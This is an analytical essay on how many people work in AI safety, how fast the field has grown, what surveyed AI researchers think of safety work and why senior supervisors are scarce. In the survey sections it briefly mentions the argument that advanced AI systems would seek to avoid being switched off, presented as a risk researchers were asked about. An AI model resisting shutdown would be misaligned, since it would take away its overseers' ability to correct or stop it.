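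The ratio also doesn't show how much safety research would be enough. A cheaper method could do more good than an expensive one if more developers adopted it, and even many new grants would achieve little without people able to lead the projects. Comparing each lab's spending on safety and capabilities research, in both salaries and computing power, would be more informative, but the labs would have to publish both figures and agree on how to distinguish the two kinds of research.

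## Counts of people and papers: how large the field is

Stephen McAleese's widely used estimate is that the AI safety workforce in 2025 was about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. His estimate for 2022 was about 300 technical and 100 non-technical. The field has certainly grown, but part of the apparent growth comes from changes in how he counted. Both totals also leave out many people who work on safety in universities and AI companies.

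### Counting organisation by organisation

McAleese lists organisations he finds through web searches and an AI research tool. For each one, he looks at the staff page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then makes what he calls an intuitive guess at how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) work on safety. His latest figures are 604 FTEs at 67 active technical organisations and 500 at 49 non-technical ones.

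The table breaks down the technical workforce by type of work. Its figures add up to 614 rather than 604 because they come from the rows of a slightly earlier version, without a duplicate entry for the nonprofit Apart Research.

| Type of work | FTEs, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Mixed or hard to classify | 200 |
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities and behaviour | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 82 |
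| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 |
| Security of AI systems | 21 |
| Eleven smaller categories | 60 |

Each organisation goes into a single category, so all 40 of Anthropic's researchers are counted under interpretability. The mixed category includes some groups that mainly train researchers, such as the fellowship programme MATS, with 20 full-time equivalents.

On the non-technical side, the earlier version had 223 FTEs in governance, 161 in research and 79 in advocacy. The European Union's AI Office and the British and American government institutes accounted for 85 of the governance FTEs.

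### Checking the growth rates

A yearly growth rate follows from two counts:

growth = (later count ÷ earlier count)^(1 ÷ years) − 1.

Over three years, technical research doubled, an average growth of 26 per cent a year, while non-technical work grew fivefold, or 71 per cent a year. Together they grew by 40 per cent a year. The curve McAleese fitted to his technical figures for 2010 to 2025 gives a lower rate for technical research, 21 per cent a year.

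One reason is that the curve includes the slow years before 2020. Another is that he assumes each organisation has always had its present size, because he knows roughly when it started but not how it grew. He therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it opened. This makes the early field look bigger than it was and its growth look slower.

McAleese estimated that the field had about 50 people in 2015. A reader who was around then remembered at most 30, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Growing from 50 people to 604 in ten years requires an increase of 28 per cent a year, while growing from 30 requires 35 per cent. In 2022 McAleese had instead assumed that each organisation grew steadily from zero, and his curve then gave 28 per cent. These rates depend heavily on assumptions about earlier staff numbers, because nobody counted the staff year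 by year.

Organisations that opened in 2023 or later provide a rough check on recent growth. They have 243 of the technical FTEs in the list, including 50 at the British AI Security Institute. If older organisations had not grown, the new ones would have raised the total from 300 in 2022 to 543 in 2025, or 22 per cent a year. Actual growth could have been lower, because some of these people moved from older groups. The comparison could also understate growth, because the 2022 total included about 80 people outside the listed organisations, some of them independent researchers, while the 2025 list has hardly any independent researchers. Growth of 20 to 30 per cent a year is therefore plausible for technical research.

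The 71 per cent annual growth in non-technical work is much harder to believe. Organisations that opened in 2023 or later have 195 of these FTEs, which alone would have raised the total from 100 to 295, or by 43 per cent a year. The older organisations have another 294, nearly three times McAleese's 2022 estimate for all non-technical work. Some of them did hire, but he also counted them more generously than he had in 2022.

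After readers objected to his first figures in 2022, McAleese settled on 4 FTEs for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. In 2025 he gave it 25. Someone who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work, or about 6, which would mean the centre had added about two people rather than 21.

Google Scholar profiles provide some independent evidence of rapid growth in governance research. In 2022 McAleese found 45 researchers who listed "AI governance" as an interest, and by 2025 there were more than 300. But researchers choose these labels themselves, and some of the 300 may have been doing similar work before the term became popular.

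### People the counts miss

Most critics of McAleese's 2025 estimate think it is too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley pointed out that it counts people at AI safety organisations rather than everyone who works on AI safety. Many academics do safety research without calling it that. He estimated that his own centre had about 18 technical FTEs, compared with McAleese's figure of 10, and noted that many Chinese groups were missing. McAleese agreed that his method leaves out people such as language-model researchers who spend only part of the week on alignment.

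Another reader noticed that McAleese had always revised the counts for past years upward. The reader calculated that, if this pattern continues, the true number is probably 50 to 100 per cent higher than the latest count, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical researchers.

The frontier labs show how much the method matters. McAleese's technical list has 85 FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. In March 2026 the columnist Parmy Olson published a count by the business intelligence firm Glass.ai, which found 373 full-time safety staff at these three companies and xAI. They made up about 3.4 per cent of more than 11,000 employees, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

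Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Its broad definition included security and the effects of chatbots on users' mental health, and it counted temporary fellows and people who report software flaws for a reward. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the figures too low, though none would give its own. Anthropic objected that Glass.ai's figure for it, 119, left out many people whose daily work is reducing risks from AI. Some of them probably do the kind of product safety work that McAleese doesn't try to count.

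80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. It says the figure of 1,100 is probably too low because it covers only organisations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. Based on his knowledge of the organisations, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd is also confident that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misalignment. 80,000 Hours has commissioned newer estimates, which are still unpublished.

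Its previous estimate, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, was 400 FTEs in early 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. It combined three methods, two of which added up staff at known organisations and gave averages of 196 and 267 technical researchers. The third included a share of the work in university computer science departments and gave 580, with a range from 125 to 1,848. Counting part-time academics can therefore double or triple the estimated size of the technical field.

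The same estimate left out about 800 people in supporting roles, with a range of 2 to 2,357. The estimate took about two days of work, and a longer study would still have required choosing which academics and support staff to include.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the whole field for 2026. If McAleese's technical total grew by 21 to 26 per cent a year, it would reach about 730 to 760 by autumn 2026. Growth could be faster now that the field has much more money, although organisations may take a year or more to hire staff with new grants.

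### Compared with the capabilities workforce

OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 roughly four years later, a growth rate of nearly 80 per cent a year. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each more than tripled their headcount. A reader of McAleese's estimate combined these figures with the growth in machine-learning papers and guessed that the capabilities workforce was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year, somewhat faster than technical safety research.

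The comparison is rough because the companies' totals include salespeople, lawyers and the safety teams themselves. Total staff can also grow quickly when a research laboratory becomes a business with hundreds of millions of customers, even if its research group grows slowly.

The number of capabilities researchers is even harder to agree on. In 2022 Todd put it at more than 100,000. McAleese thought it was far lower, since he would count only people who advance the state of the art. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, a 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, tries to separate jobs that develop AI from the wider range of AI-related jobs in earlier figures, but its category is still broader than McAleese's. Anyone who compares 600 safety researchers with 100,000 capabilities researchers is defining the second group much more broadly than the first.

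### Safety's share of published research

Counts of papers include researchers whom lists of organisations miss, but they require deciding which papers are about safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown points out that AI safety has no authoritative journal and no single category in the main research archives. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists five earlier attempts to classify AI research, the latest of which covers only technical safety work done before a system's release.

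ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2 per cent of all AI research. The yearly number rose by 312 per cent over the period, or about 33 per cent a year. ETO trained a machine-learning model to find these articles among hundreds of millions of academic publications. It defined safety very broadly, to include security and related concerns, and the model sometimes picks out articles that don't belong.

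The latest edition, which covers 2019 to 2024, lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author. These are 21 per cent of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, about a tenth of all AI research. So there are about 2 million AI articles overall, and a little under 3 per cent of them are on safety. ETO changed its database and its classification of research fields between the two editions, so part of the increase from 2 per cent may be artificial.

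McAleese's 604 researchers can't have written most of the 56,000 articles, because each would have had to publish about 15 a year. Most must come from people in ordinary university departments and companies who study robustness, security or reliability, and many of these people wouldn't call themselves AI safety researchers.

ETO's figures also support the complaint about missing Chinese groups. McAleese's technical list includes one Chinese research group, with 10 people, but ETO counts 588 safety articles from Tsinghua University, second only to Carnegie Mellon's 646. Output by authors in China grew by 365 per cent between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66 per cent in the United States. China's real output is larger, because ETO counts only articles in English.

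A narrower and more recent count covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Its compilers, who had a small grant from BlueDot Impact, used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into four groups: safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent, in the safety group.

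| Year | Safety papers | All other papers | Safety's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,692 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,643 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,643 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,950 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,518 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,535 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 11,505 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 10,980 | 8.3% |

Between 2023 and 2025 the number of safety papers rose more than sevenfold, while the number of other machine learning papers rose by about three-quarters. Yet the safety workforce seems to have grown more slowly than the staff of the frontier labs. One explanation for the mismatch is that the labs keep much of their capabilities research secret. Another is that many of the new safety papers come from people outside McAleese's list.

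The compilers found support for the second explanation. They searched the papers' author affiliations and acknowledgements for safety organisations, fellowships and funders. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 named at least one, compared with 150 of the 954 papers they could search from 2026, or 16 per cent. They think they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, far too few to change the result.

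The sharp rise from 2024 fits the idea that hostility kept academics away until ChatGPT made the subject respectable, and the idea that professors would join once safety research mostly meant experiments on language models. But some of the rise may reflect relabelling, because a researcher who has always studied how to fool image classifiers can now do similar work on chatbots and call it safety. The boundary between safety and reliability is also vague, so a different language model might classify some of the work differently.

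Counts of conference papers are a poor measure of how much research is done on some topics. The three conferences accepted 657 papers on interpretability and 457 on training models to behave as intended, but only nine on controlling untrustworthy systems. The count also leaves out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts.

### Experience and quality

An FTE is a unit of time, so it is an especially bad measure of senior researchers. A professor who spends half a day a week on safety counts as 0.1, even if she directs five doctoral students in that time, while a full-time fellow who finished an introductory course last month counts as 1. Adding more part-time academics would therefore raise the FTE total only slightly, but could greatly increase the number of people able to supervise.

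McAleese's method doesn't show how many researchers are senior. It would give the same total of 600 for a field of 100 research leads with five contributors each as for one of 20 leads with 29 each. ETO and the compilers of the conference count don't report how senior the authors are either.

Some of the conference results suggest how senior and junior people work together. The MATS fellowship led 48 safety papers, more than any other organisation. Google DeepMind led 42 but had authors on 107, and OpenAI and Anthropic also often had authors on papers led by others. The compilers think this is because researchers at the labs often mentor or co-author outside projects. If so, some of the field's supervision comes from people whose main job is elsewhere.

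Output also varies widely between researchers. Price's law, a rule of thumb about scientific publishing, holds that half of a field's work comes from a number of people equal to the square root of its membership. On McAleese's totals, half the work would have come from 20 of 400 people in 2022 and 33 of 1,100 in 2025. This most productive group would have grown by about two-thirds while the field nearly tripled. Nobody appears to have tested the rule on AI safety.

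McAleese used a different rule, Lotka's law, which he fitted to six months of posts on the Alignment Forum in 2022. About 80 people had written one post, and the number who had written *x* posts was roughly 80 ÷ *x*^2.3, which gives about 16 people with two posts and six with three. If newcomers follow the same pattern, doubling the number of researchers will double the number of posts. But newcomers may be less experienced on average than current researchers, and the number of posts doesn't measure their quality.

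## Surveys: the age of safety researchers and the views of the wider AI field

Unlike headcounts, surveys can show how old safety researchers are and how long they have been in the field, at least for those who respond. They can also test whether AI safety lacks senior people because experienced AI researchers reject the subject.

### How old safety researchers are

In spring 2024, AE Studio posted a questionnaire on LessWrong, and about 125 technical alignment researchers completed it. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that most were under 30. Only about 40 per cent had been in the field for two years or more, though 18 per cent said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

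A growing field has many newcomers. If technical research grew by 26 per cent a year, as McAleese's counts suggest, and nobody left, 37 per cent of researchers would have arrived within the past two years. In the AE Studio survey, about 60 per cent of respondents had. Turnover may account for some of the difference, since newcomers often replace people who leave. Another likely reason is that the survey reached newcomers more easily than established researchers.

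A LessWrong reader who had started the questionnaire but not finished it made much the same criticism. The reader expected most respondents to be junior, many of them without a full-time job in the field, and the leaders among them to run young and poorly funded organisations. AE Studio's team replied that about 80 per cent of respondents had funding for their work and about 75 per cent had done it for more than a year. Respondents came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and about twenty other organisations. The company had promised to give $40 to charity for each eligible response to the 15-minute questionnaire.

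The reply makes it likely that most respondents worked on alignment, but it doesn't show how senior they were. Someone on a second fellowship can have both funding and a year's experience, and an organisation could be listed because a single intern responded. About two-thirds of the donations AE Studio itemised went to AI Safety Camp and MATS, which both train newcomers. If respondents chose the charities, many may have recently taken part in these programmes.

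The sample was large, perhaps a quarter of all technical safety researchers at the time, but it could still be misleading if respondents differed in age from other researchers. If 60 per cent of respondents were under 30 but only 45 per cent of the others were, most of the field would have been 30 or older. The survey also left out people who work on governance.

In a smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) questioned 111 AI experts, including about ten safety researchers, most of whom he had reached through the ERA fellowship in Cambridge. The academics had a median of about five years' professional experience in machine learning, more than any other group, so the safety researchers had less, though ten people are too few for a reliable comparison.

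AE Studio's figures also predate most of the recent growth in funding. Since then, the field has attracted both new graduates and people with long careers in other fields, so its average age could have risen or fallen.

### Young compared with whom?

AI researchers in general are young too. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 of them, only three of whom were already working on alignment. Nearly all were chosen from papers submitted to the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. Gates estimated their ages from the year they finished their first degree. The median was 30, and the range was 19 to 56. Thirty-eight were doctoral students and only three were full professors.

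*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey of 524 machine-learning authors from autumn 2019. On average, they had graduated in 2009. If that was their first degree and they earned it at 22, they were about 32 when surveyed, and the authors who didn't respond were about a year older.

The typical safety researcher was therefore probably a few years younger than the typical AI researcher. The median American worker is in their early forties, so most of the age gap between safety researchers and ordinary workers also exists between AI researchers in general and ordinary workers. However, doctoral students write many conference papers, so AI company employees may be older than the people in either sample.

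AI safety's links to effective altruism don't seem to explain the remaining difference. AE Studio also surveyed about 250 effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment, recruiting them through a similar forum in the same month. Most were over 30, and about 65 per cent had been in the movement for at least two years.

Safety researchers differ from other AI researchers more in experience than in age. Gates's interviewees who had started a doctorate had done so a median of six years earlier, while most of AE Studio's respondents had worked in alignment for less than two years. The two measures aren't quite comparable, because AE Studio's survey counts an engineer who moved into alignment after ten years in machine learning as a newcomer. But a 29-year-old with six years of research experience has usually taken several projects from first idea to publication, and is more likely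 to be ready to supervise others than a 29-year-old who started last year.

### What AI researchers think of safety research

The most widely used question on the subject is whether AI safety should get more priority. When AI Impacts, a research group, first surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 47 per cent said it should. In the 2019 survey, 68 per cent of the 284 people who answered the question agreed, and about 5 per cent wanted less. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 70 per cent wanted more, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

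The rise between 2016 and 2019 may partly reflect a change of definition. The 2019 survey defined AI safety broadly, as work that makes systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. About 15 per cent of respondents chose "very familiar", the option for people who had worked on the topic, but the count in the previous section classed only 0.3 per cent of that year's conference papers as safety papers. Many respondents were probably thinking of ordinary reliability work, and some were in effect asking for more attention to their own subject.

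These results suggest that many AI researchers supported safety research well before ChatGPT. David Krueger's memories of ridicule date from around 2013, but by 2016 nearly half of AI researchers already wanted more safety research. The share who wanted it to have more priority hardly changed between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, although ChatGPT came out between them. ChatGPT may have had more effect on what researchers chose to study, since safety papers at the main conferences became much more common soon after its release.

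AI researchers can support safety research without agreeing with its advocates. In the 2023 survey, 55 per cent of respondents thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the group invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. About a quarter of respondents put the chance at 25 per cent or more.

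Respondents also came to expect advanced AI sooner. In the 2023 survey, they thought there was an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. In the next year's survey, the date was 2042. When asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, respondents answered 2098. Nobody has a good explanation for the 56-year gap between the answers to two such similar questions. The estimates of extinction risk may be just as sensitive to wording, so the change from 5 to 10 per cent is more informative than either figure.

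Field asked about the danger more directly. His respondents rated their agreement with several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The last three columns of the table give each group's average score.

| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
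|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both of the first two statements. Holding both views is reasonable, since someone can think that others exaggerate a danger and still want specialists to study it. Very few respondents considered safety work a waste of time, and people in industry rejected the idea most firmly.

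Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement. In his survey, 63 per cent of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the concept better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who doubt the danger have little reason to read about it.

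His own experiment gives little support to the unfamiliarity explanation. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of three short warnings about advanced technology or a short, ordinary news article about AI. None of the texts changed opinions much. A few pages may be too little to change anyone's mind, and only 87 people reached the last third of the survey.

Opinions from 2024 may already be out of date. The online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 22 per cent thought that AGI already existed and another 24 per cent expected it within two years. Cybernews defined AGI as about the level of a well-educated person across many intellectual tasks, which is easier to meet than Field's definition. Even so, few of these researchers are likely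 to think AGI is too far away to matter.

Almost four in ten of the 103 Cybernews respondents wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping it, which is probably the same result with those two answers combined. In the long run, 49 per cent of the Cybernews respondents expected AI to be good for humanity. With so few respondents, chance alone could shift any of these figures by nearly 10 percentage points, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part.

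### Do senior researchers reject the subject?

A majority of all AI researchers could support safety work even if most professors opposed it. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* compared researchers by experience in AI Impacts' 2022 survey data and found that those with up to five years' experience saw greater risks from advanced AI and were more sympathetic to alignment research than their more experienced colleagues. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student, got the same impression from conversations with more than 100 academics.

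Most senior researchers may have wanted more safety research even if a larger share of junior researchers did. For example, if the two groups were the same size and differed by 20 percentage points, an overall figure of 70 per cent would mean that 80 per cent of junior researchers and 60 per cent of senior ones wanted more.

Age made little difference to how people responded to the two arguments Gates presented in each interview: that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that they would have reasons to avoid being switched off. Those who rejected the arguments were, if anything, slightly younger. They also had a lower average h-index, a measure of how many widely cited papers a researcher has written. People at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept the arguments, and senior people were more likely to have heard of AI safety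 and alignment.

These correlations are weak to moderate, and Gates checked many of them without correcting for the chance that a few would look significant by luck. People may also be more agreeable in a 40-to-60-minute conversation than in an anonymous questionnaire. AI Impacts' larger sample is therefore better evidence that senior researchers are somewhat more sceptical, while Gates's interviews suggest that the most successful researchers are not especially sceptical.

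Both conclusions could be wrong if senior sceptics tend not to answer surveys. The 2019 survey allows a partial check because its organisers compared respondents with non-respondents. Senior people were less likely to answer. Doctoral students made up 33 per cent of respondents but only 20 per cent of non-respondents, and the average h-index was 14.4 among respondents and 19.7 among non-respondents.

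This probably had little effect on the main result. Suppose 80 per cent of the doctoral students wanted more safety research. For the total to be 68 per cent, about 62 per cent of the other respondents must have wanted it too. If everyone invited had answered, and the percentage within each group had stayed the same, the total would have fallen only to 66 per cent.

A more serious problem would arise if people who cared about safety were more likely to respond, whatever their seniority. The 284 people who answered the question were about 9 per cent of those invited, and 68 per cent of them wanted more safety research. If only 48 per cent of the others did, there would be no majority for it among all those invited. The organisers could not rule this out. Field had the same worry about his own survey, which is partly why he reported the answers of academics, industry staff and safety researchers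 separately.

AI Impacts also thinks its latest survey sample includes too few people from the frontier labs, because the labs now publish less in the venues it used to find respondents. The labs employ many experienced researchers whose opinions most affect what companies build, so missing them is a bigger loss than missing the same number of other researchers.

### Why approval seldom leads to a change of career

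Many AI researchers in the surveys approve of safety research, which fits poorly with the idea that AI safety has few senior researchers because most of the profession thinks the subject is foolish. A better explanation has to account for why so few of the people who approve of the research do it.

The wording of the survey question is part of the explanation. Respondents can say that safety deserves more priority without giving anything up or saying what should get less. Someone who wants safety's share of AI research to rise from 2 to 3 per cent gives the same answer as someone who wants it to rise to 50 per cent. The question is also about what society or the field should do, not what the respondent plans to do.

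Among Gates's interviewees, 95 responded to the first argument and 55 of them accepted it at some point in the conversation, although at least 18 of those 55 also rejected it at another point. Gates also asked 55 interviewees, not all of them the same 55, whether they would work on alignment, and 13 (24 per cent) were potentially interested. The true share among AI researchers is probably lower, because Gates tended to skip the question with people who had dismissed the arguments.

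Those who weren't interested mostly said it was not their problem to solve, since they had other priorities and skills. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems first, and others thought they were too far from the leading edge of AI research to help. Only those who wanted examples were doubting the evidence, and that obstacle should have become smaller since 2022, because safety researchers now run most of their experiments on existing models.

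These answers fit Wei Dai's experience of leaving the problem to others better than Richard Ngo's theory that older researchers resist new fields. But the interviews can't fully separate the two explanations, because researchers might also say "it's not my field" to politely turn down an idea they find unconvincing.

Almost all of the 13 who were interested said they would need to learn more about the problem, or need a more specific research question or some incentive. They wanted a project close to what they already did. A computer-vision researcher, for example, might add one alignment paper to an existing research programme, but would be much less willing to abandon the programme.

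Gates wrote to the interviewees again five to six months later, and 82 of the 86 people contacted replied. About half said that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. None of this second group had told Gates during the interview that they were interested in alignment research. Stated interest therefore seems to be a poor guide to who will act, although the group was only about a dozen people and nobody checked what they had done.

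The field could grow a great deal by recruiting relatively few people. In Gates's whole sample, 13 per cent said they were potentially interested. If the same were true of the almost 20,000 people on AI Impacts' latest mailing list, that would be about 2,600 people, more than four times McAleese's estimate of the technical safety workforce in 2025. Even a tenth of them would be a large addition, particularly if they included experienced researchers who could supervise others.

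In early 2021, AI Safety Support surveyed people interested in AI safety, about half of whom had probably come from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos on the subject. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that those in industry mostly wanted jobs, internships and fellowships, while academics were more interested in reading lists, overviews and project ideas. Academics were also less concerned about funding than people in industry. Extra grant money alone may therefore attract fewer professors than engineers, because a professor who already has a salary and students still needs a safety question that suits their expertise.

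## Interviews and case histories: the shortage of people who can supervise

A newcomer with a good safety question still needs someone who can tell when the research is going wrong, and employers say such people are hard to find. The most detailed accounts of the shortage come from two sets of interviews by MATS, a fellowship programme.

### What employers wanted in 2024 and 2025

In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS held 31 interviews for a report called *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. They spoke to senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, policy experts and others for half an hour to two hours each, and promised them anonymity. MATS Research followed up in late 2025 with 23 interviews at organisations it chose from its own knowledge of the field, including a few that work on governance.

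The 2024 report divides researchers into Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers. Iterators run many experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next experiment. Connectors develop original theories about AI risk and use them to decide which experiments are worth doing. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers, but are best at managing people and projects or explaining the work to others. The categories are loose, and many experienced researchers fit more than one.

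| Type | Demand in early 2024 | Demand in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterator | High at almost every kind of organisation | Still high, but employers expected AI to take over much of the work |
| Connector | Low, except for people with a strong record | Most technical organisations expected it to rise within two years |
| Amplifier | Highest at organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Growing, especially in governance |

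Most small organisations existed to pursue one founder's idea, so in 2024 they wanted Iterators to test that idea rather than another Connector with a different idea. One interviewee complained that few of the many people with big ideas had good ones. Once an organisation approached 20 staff, it usually needed Amplifiers to help manage them. Some employers would have liked managers who also had a strong research vision, but found that people with strong visions were often bad at compromise.

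The 2024 interviewees disagreed about what the field would need later. By late 2025, most of the technical organisations in the second study expected Connectors to become more valuable because AI would do more of the routine experiments, but that study covered a broader mix of organisations than the first. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS Research replied that it had not formally checked.

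MATS has a stake in the answers. Its 2025 report calls fellowships crucial for hiring and ends with a request for donations. But the main finding does less to support the case for a programme that trains newcomers, since employers who have no time to supervise gain little from more applicants.

### How the shortage sustains itself

According to MATS Research, a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality suffers. Philanthropic budgets have grown several-fold since 2024, but money doesn't directly remove this limit. If an organisation can pay ten new researchers but has time to guide only two, it will either hire two or look for people who need hardly any guidance.

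Many employers look for people who need hardly any guidance, which usually means people with experience. They also have no time to correct a bad choice, so they rely most on having worked with the applicant, and next on a recommendation from a colleague who has. Publications and interviews count for less. An ordinary academic reference counts for very little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

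A capable beginner without contacts may therefore get neither a job nor the supervised experience that would lead to a good reference. Because there are few such jobs, few people learn to lead research, and the field still lacks supervisors.

Fellowships help people enter the field because mentors can observe their work and recommend them later. But employers told MATS Research that three months is often too short to show who can work independently and who does well only under close guidance. Some wanted longer placements. Others proposed four-week trials purely for hiring, which would let them assess four to five times as many people but produce less research. Employers also wanted mentors to write standard evaluations of each fellow's judgement, speed, communication and independence. These could reduce bad hires and help people without famous referees, but they wouldn't give supervisors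 more time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has 100 supervisors who each guide three juniors, so it has 300 places. If each supervisor turns one junior into a new supervisor every four years, the number of supervisors grows by about 19 per cent a year and doubles to 200, giving the field 600 places after four years. If there were also 300 suitable applicants at the start and their number grew by 40 per cent a year, there would be about 1,150 by then, almost two for every place. Extra money for junior salaries wouldn't create more places.

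The field could give each supervisor five juniors instead, which would create 500 places immediately. But if the juniors got so little attention that each supervisor needed six years to produce another, growth would fall to about 12 per cent a year. After roughly nine years, the field would have fewer places than if it had kept to three juniors each. Recruiting experienced people from outside would work faster. The field trains about 19 new supervisors itself in the first year, so ten outside recruits would raise that year's growth from 19 to 29 per cent.

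The interviews make the mechanism plausible, but they don't show how much of the shortage it explains. Some larger organisations had the capacity to take on more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found that many fellowships accept fewer participants than they have room for, which suggests that a lack of mentors isn't the only limit. It also cites BlueDot research that found the same need for senior people, but warns that much of the public information on hiring comes from MATS and its co-director Ryan Kidd. Several articles that report a shortage may therefore rely on the same few sources.

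### If AI does the junior work

Employers expect AI to make senior people even more important. Some teams at frontier labs told MATS Research that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and teams increasingly let AI agents write entire features. Experienced engineers get more out of these agents because they notice badly designed code and can explain what is wrong with it. Junior engineers often accept such code and build on it until somebody has to rewrite it.

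In late 2025, the organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. They expected to need more people with "research taste", the ability to choose promising questions, keep a project to a sensible size and decide what to do first without constant guidance. But people learn much of this judgement by doing junior work under someone who already has it.

In the invented example, suppose AI lets each supervisor work with one junior instead of three, so the field has only 100 junior places. If one junior in three still becomes a supervisor over four years, the number of supervisors grows by about 7 per cent a year instead of 19. Research could still speed up for a while, since AI would be doing the missing juniors' work, but the field would have fewer people able to judge the results.

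AI could also ease the shortage by taking over some of the supervision. If an AI system could reliably answer juniors' routine questions about code or statistics, a supervisor might guide five juniors as effectively as three. The 2025 report mentions no employer who expected this. However, its questions to employers were about which people they would need, and an employer can need fewer juniors even while each one becomes easier to train.

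### Managers and operations staff

Some of a supervisor's work requires little research taste, such as keeping a project on schedule, noticing when two colleagues have stopped talking to each other and arranging access to computing power. MATS employs research managers who guide, coordinate and support its fellows alongside the mentors. By one rough guess, each new safety team at an existing organisation needs one or two Amplifiers as managers and five to ten Iterators.

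Training or recruiting Amplifiers may be the easiest way to expand the field, and Kidd called them its low-hanging fruit on the podcast Into AI Safety. As yams and colleagues point out, ordinary employers already teach people to manage staff and projects. Iterators from outside the field can need six months or more of extra training. Connectors are nearly impossible to hire from outside because they learn by discussing AI safety at length with experts, who have little time.

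Research managers are among the hardest people to find, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, as are the senior operations staff who run an organisation's finances, contracts and recruitment. A good head of operations can enable an organisation to hire several more researchers. Finance and legal specialists can often come from outside the field, but people who run fellowships or other programmes usually need to know it well. Employers often have to choose between committed juniors and experienced people who are less committed to the mission.

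Not every organisation feels the shortage. In interviews with a handful of AI safety organisations in 2026, someone who matches candidates with jobs said about half of the roles were close to operations. A small research organisation said operations hiring was not one of its main problems, because it had recently filled its vacancy through a personal referral. Both accounts can be right, since an organisation with good contacts may never notice how few suitable people there are outside its network.

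The interviewees also disagreed about how much a research manager needs to know about AI safety. Some thought even an excellent project manager would struggle without a research background. Others thought an experienced person could learn enough in weeks. One organisation had hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions, and said this person learned enough within weeks to make it much more efficient. A reader of the interviews doubted that most people could learn so fast without a lot of individual mentoring. If so, mentoring managers hired from outside the field would take up some of the time they were meant to save.

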